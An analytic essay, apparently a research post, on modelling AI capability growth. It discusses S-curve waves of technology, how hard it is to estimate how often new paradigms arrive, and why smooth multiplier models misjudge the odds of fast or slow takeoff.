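*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows mathematically how a series of waves can look like one exponential. It treats capability as the product of several technologies. Each technology is a wave that improves along an S-curve, and when one levels off, the next is improving fast. If every wave eventually multiplies capability a hundredfold and a new one starts every two years, capability grows tenfold a year on average, whatever the exact shape of each wave. The growth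 ends if new waves stop arriving.

Ge and colleagues' attempt to fit such a model also shows the practical problem with adding parameters. They used one S-curve for basic language models and another for reasoning, so they had to fit six parameters to data on 15 models. A single S-curve with three parameters came closer to the data, although they fitted the two versions by different criteria. The two-curve version predicted that growth in reasoning would start to slow in June 2026. In November, METR reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues had presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and a different second curve could have fitted the same 15 models.

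### Too few paradigms to fit

Researchers disagree on how many paradigms AI has had, and only the transformer appears in all three accounts below. Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) counts 125 named network designs between 2012 and 2024. The number of new designs peaked at 16 in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and again at 19 in 2021, when researchers developed new kinds of image models. Scott Alexander's list has six landmarks since the 1950s, including reasoning and training on human feedback.

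If the correct count is three breakthroughs in 14 years and they arrive at a constant average rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from 4 to 63 percent a year, or an average wait of 1.6 to 23 years. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the estimate would require about 25 breakthroughs, which would take more than a century at the historical pace.

The other parameters are even harder to estimate, because each paradigm provides only one observation of its size, its build-up and its later returns. A modeller who includes them all has to borrow values from other technologies or choose them by judgement. With wide enough ranges, the more detailed model could produce almost any forecast. The simpler model may well be better for estimating only a median date.

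In the design count, the last new variant of a recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) appeared in 2015, two years before the transformer. This might be a sign of build-up, with researchers running short of ideas for the old design before they found a new one. But this is only one transition, and a list of named designs leaves out many improvements to existing ones.

### Where the smooth multiplier fails

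A smooth curve can give a reasonable median and still be badly wrong about unlikely outcomes. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this weakness in their own model. In the example where refinement alone has an r of 0.8, twelve doublings take 8.4 months if the new paradigm arrives after the sixth and 20 months if it never arrives. The smooth forecast of 8.9 months is close to the first figure but less than half the second.

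Random timing also matters much more when the steps are large. If the baseline's twelve doublings came as three sixteenfold steps, they would take ten months on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 months. They would have a 20 percent chance of taking less than five months and a 17 percent chance of taking more than fifteen. Someone preparing for a very fast takeoff would care more about the chance of finishing in under five months than about the average.

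The fastest scenarios involve a paradigm that needs little refinement. Some people in the field think a more brain-like AI might need at most 30 person-years of research between its first impressive results and superintelligence. A thousand researchers could supply that much labour in 11 days, though some of the work would probably have to happen in sequence. Others expect such an approach to start inefficient and improve gradually. A model fitted to the past pace of progress gives almost no weight to the first view, regardless of how strong the arguments for it are.

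A smooth trend is also unreliable if research by AI systems makes new paradigms arrive sooner. In *From AGI to ASI*, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) list paradigm shifts and recursive improvement as separate pathways to superintelligence, alongside scaling and large groups of cooperating agents. The first two could merge in a takeoff, because AI systems would do the research that finds new paradigms.

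Suppose new paradigms arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year when the baseline takeoff begins. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one during the 8.9 months is 7 percent. If the rate rises with the contribution of research labour, which grows 64-fold, the chance is 60 percent, and half of the expected arrivals come in the last five or six weeks. The historical trend reflects how often new paradigms arrived in the past relative to other progress. If AI researchers were much better at refinement than at finding new paradigms, new paradigms would account for a smaller share of progress, and a smooth forecast might be too fast.

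Finally, a single multiplier can't represent progress shifting from some abilities to others. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. They note that this would be too cautious if somebody found an architecture that scales better. A measure of progress can also go to infinity while some abilities remain limited. Ord's example is an AI system's average time between failures, which goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100 percent. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the system might still learn slowly from new data or lack creativity.

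Such a gap could limit the takeoff. Suppose 80 percent of AI research speeds up in proportion to S, but the other 20 percent requires an ability that current methods don't improve. After S doubles twelve times, research as a whole would be only about five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. A new paradigm that supplied the missing ability could then make research hundreds of times faster, even if it left measured software efficiency unchanged.
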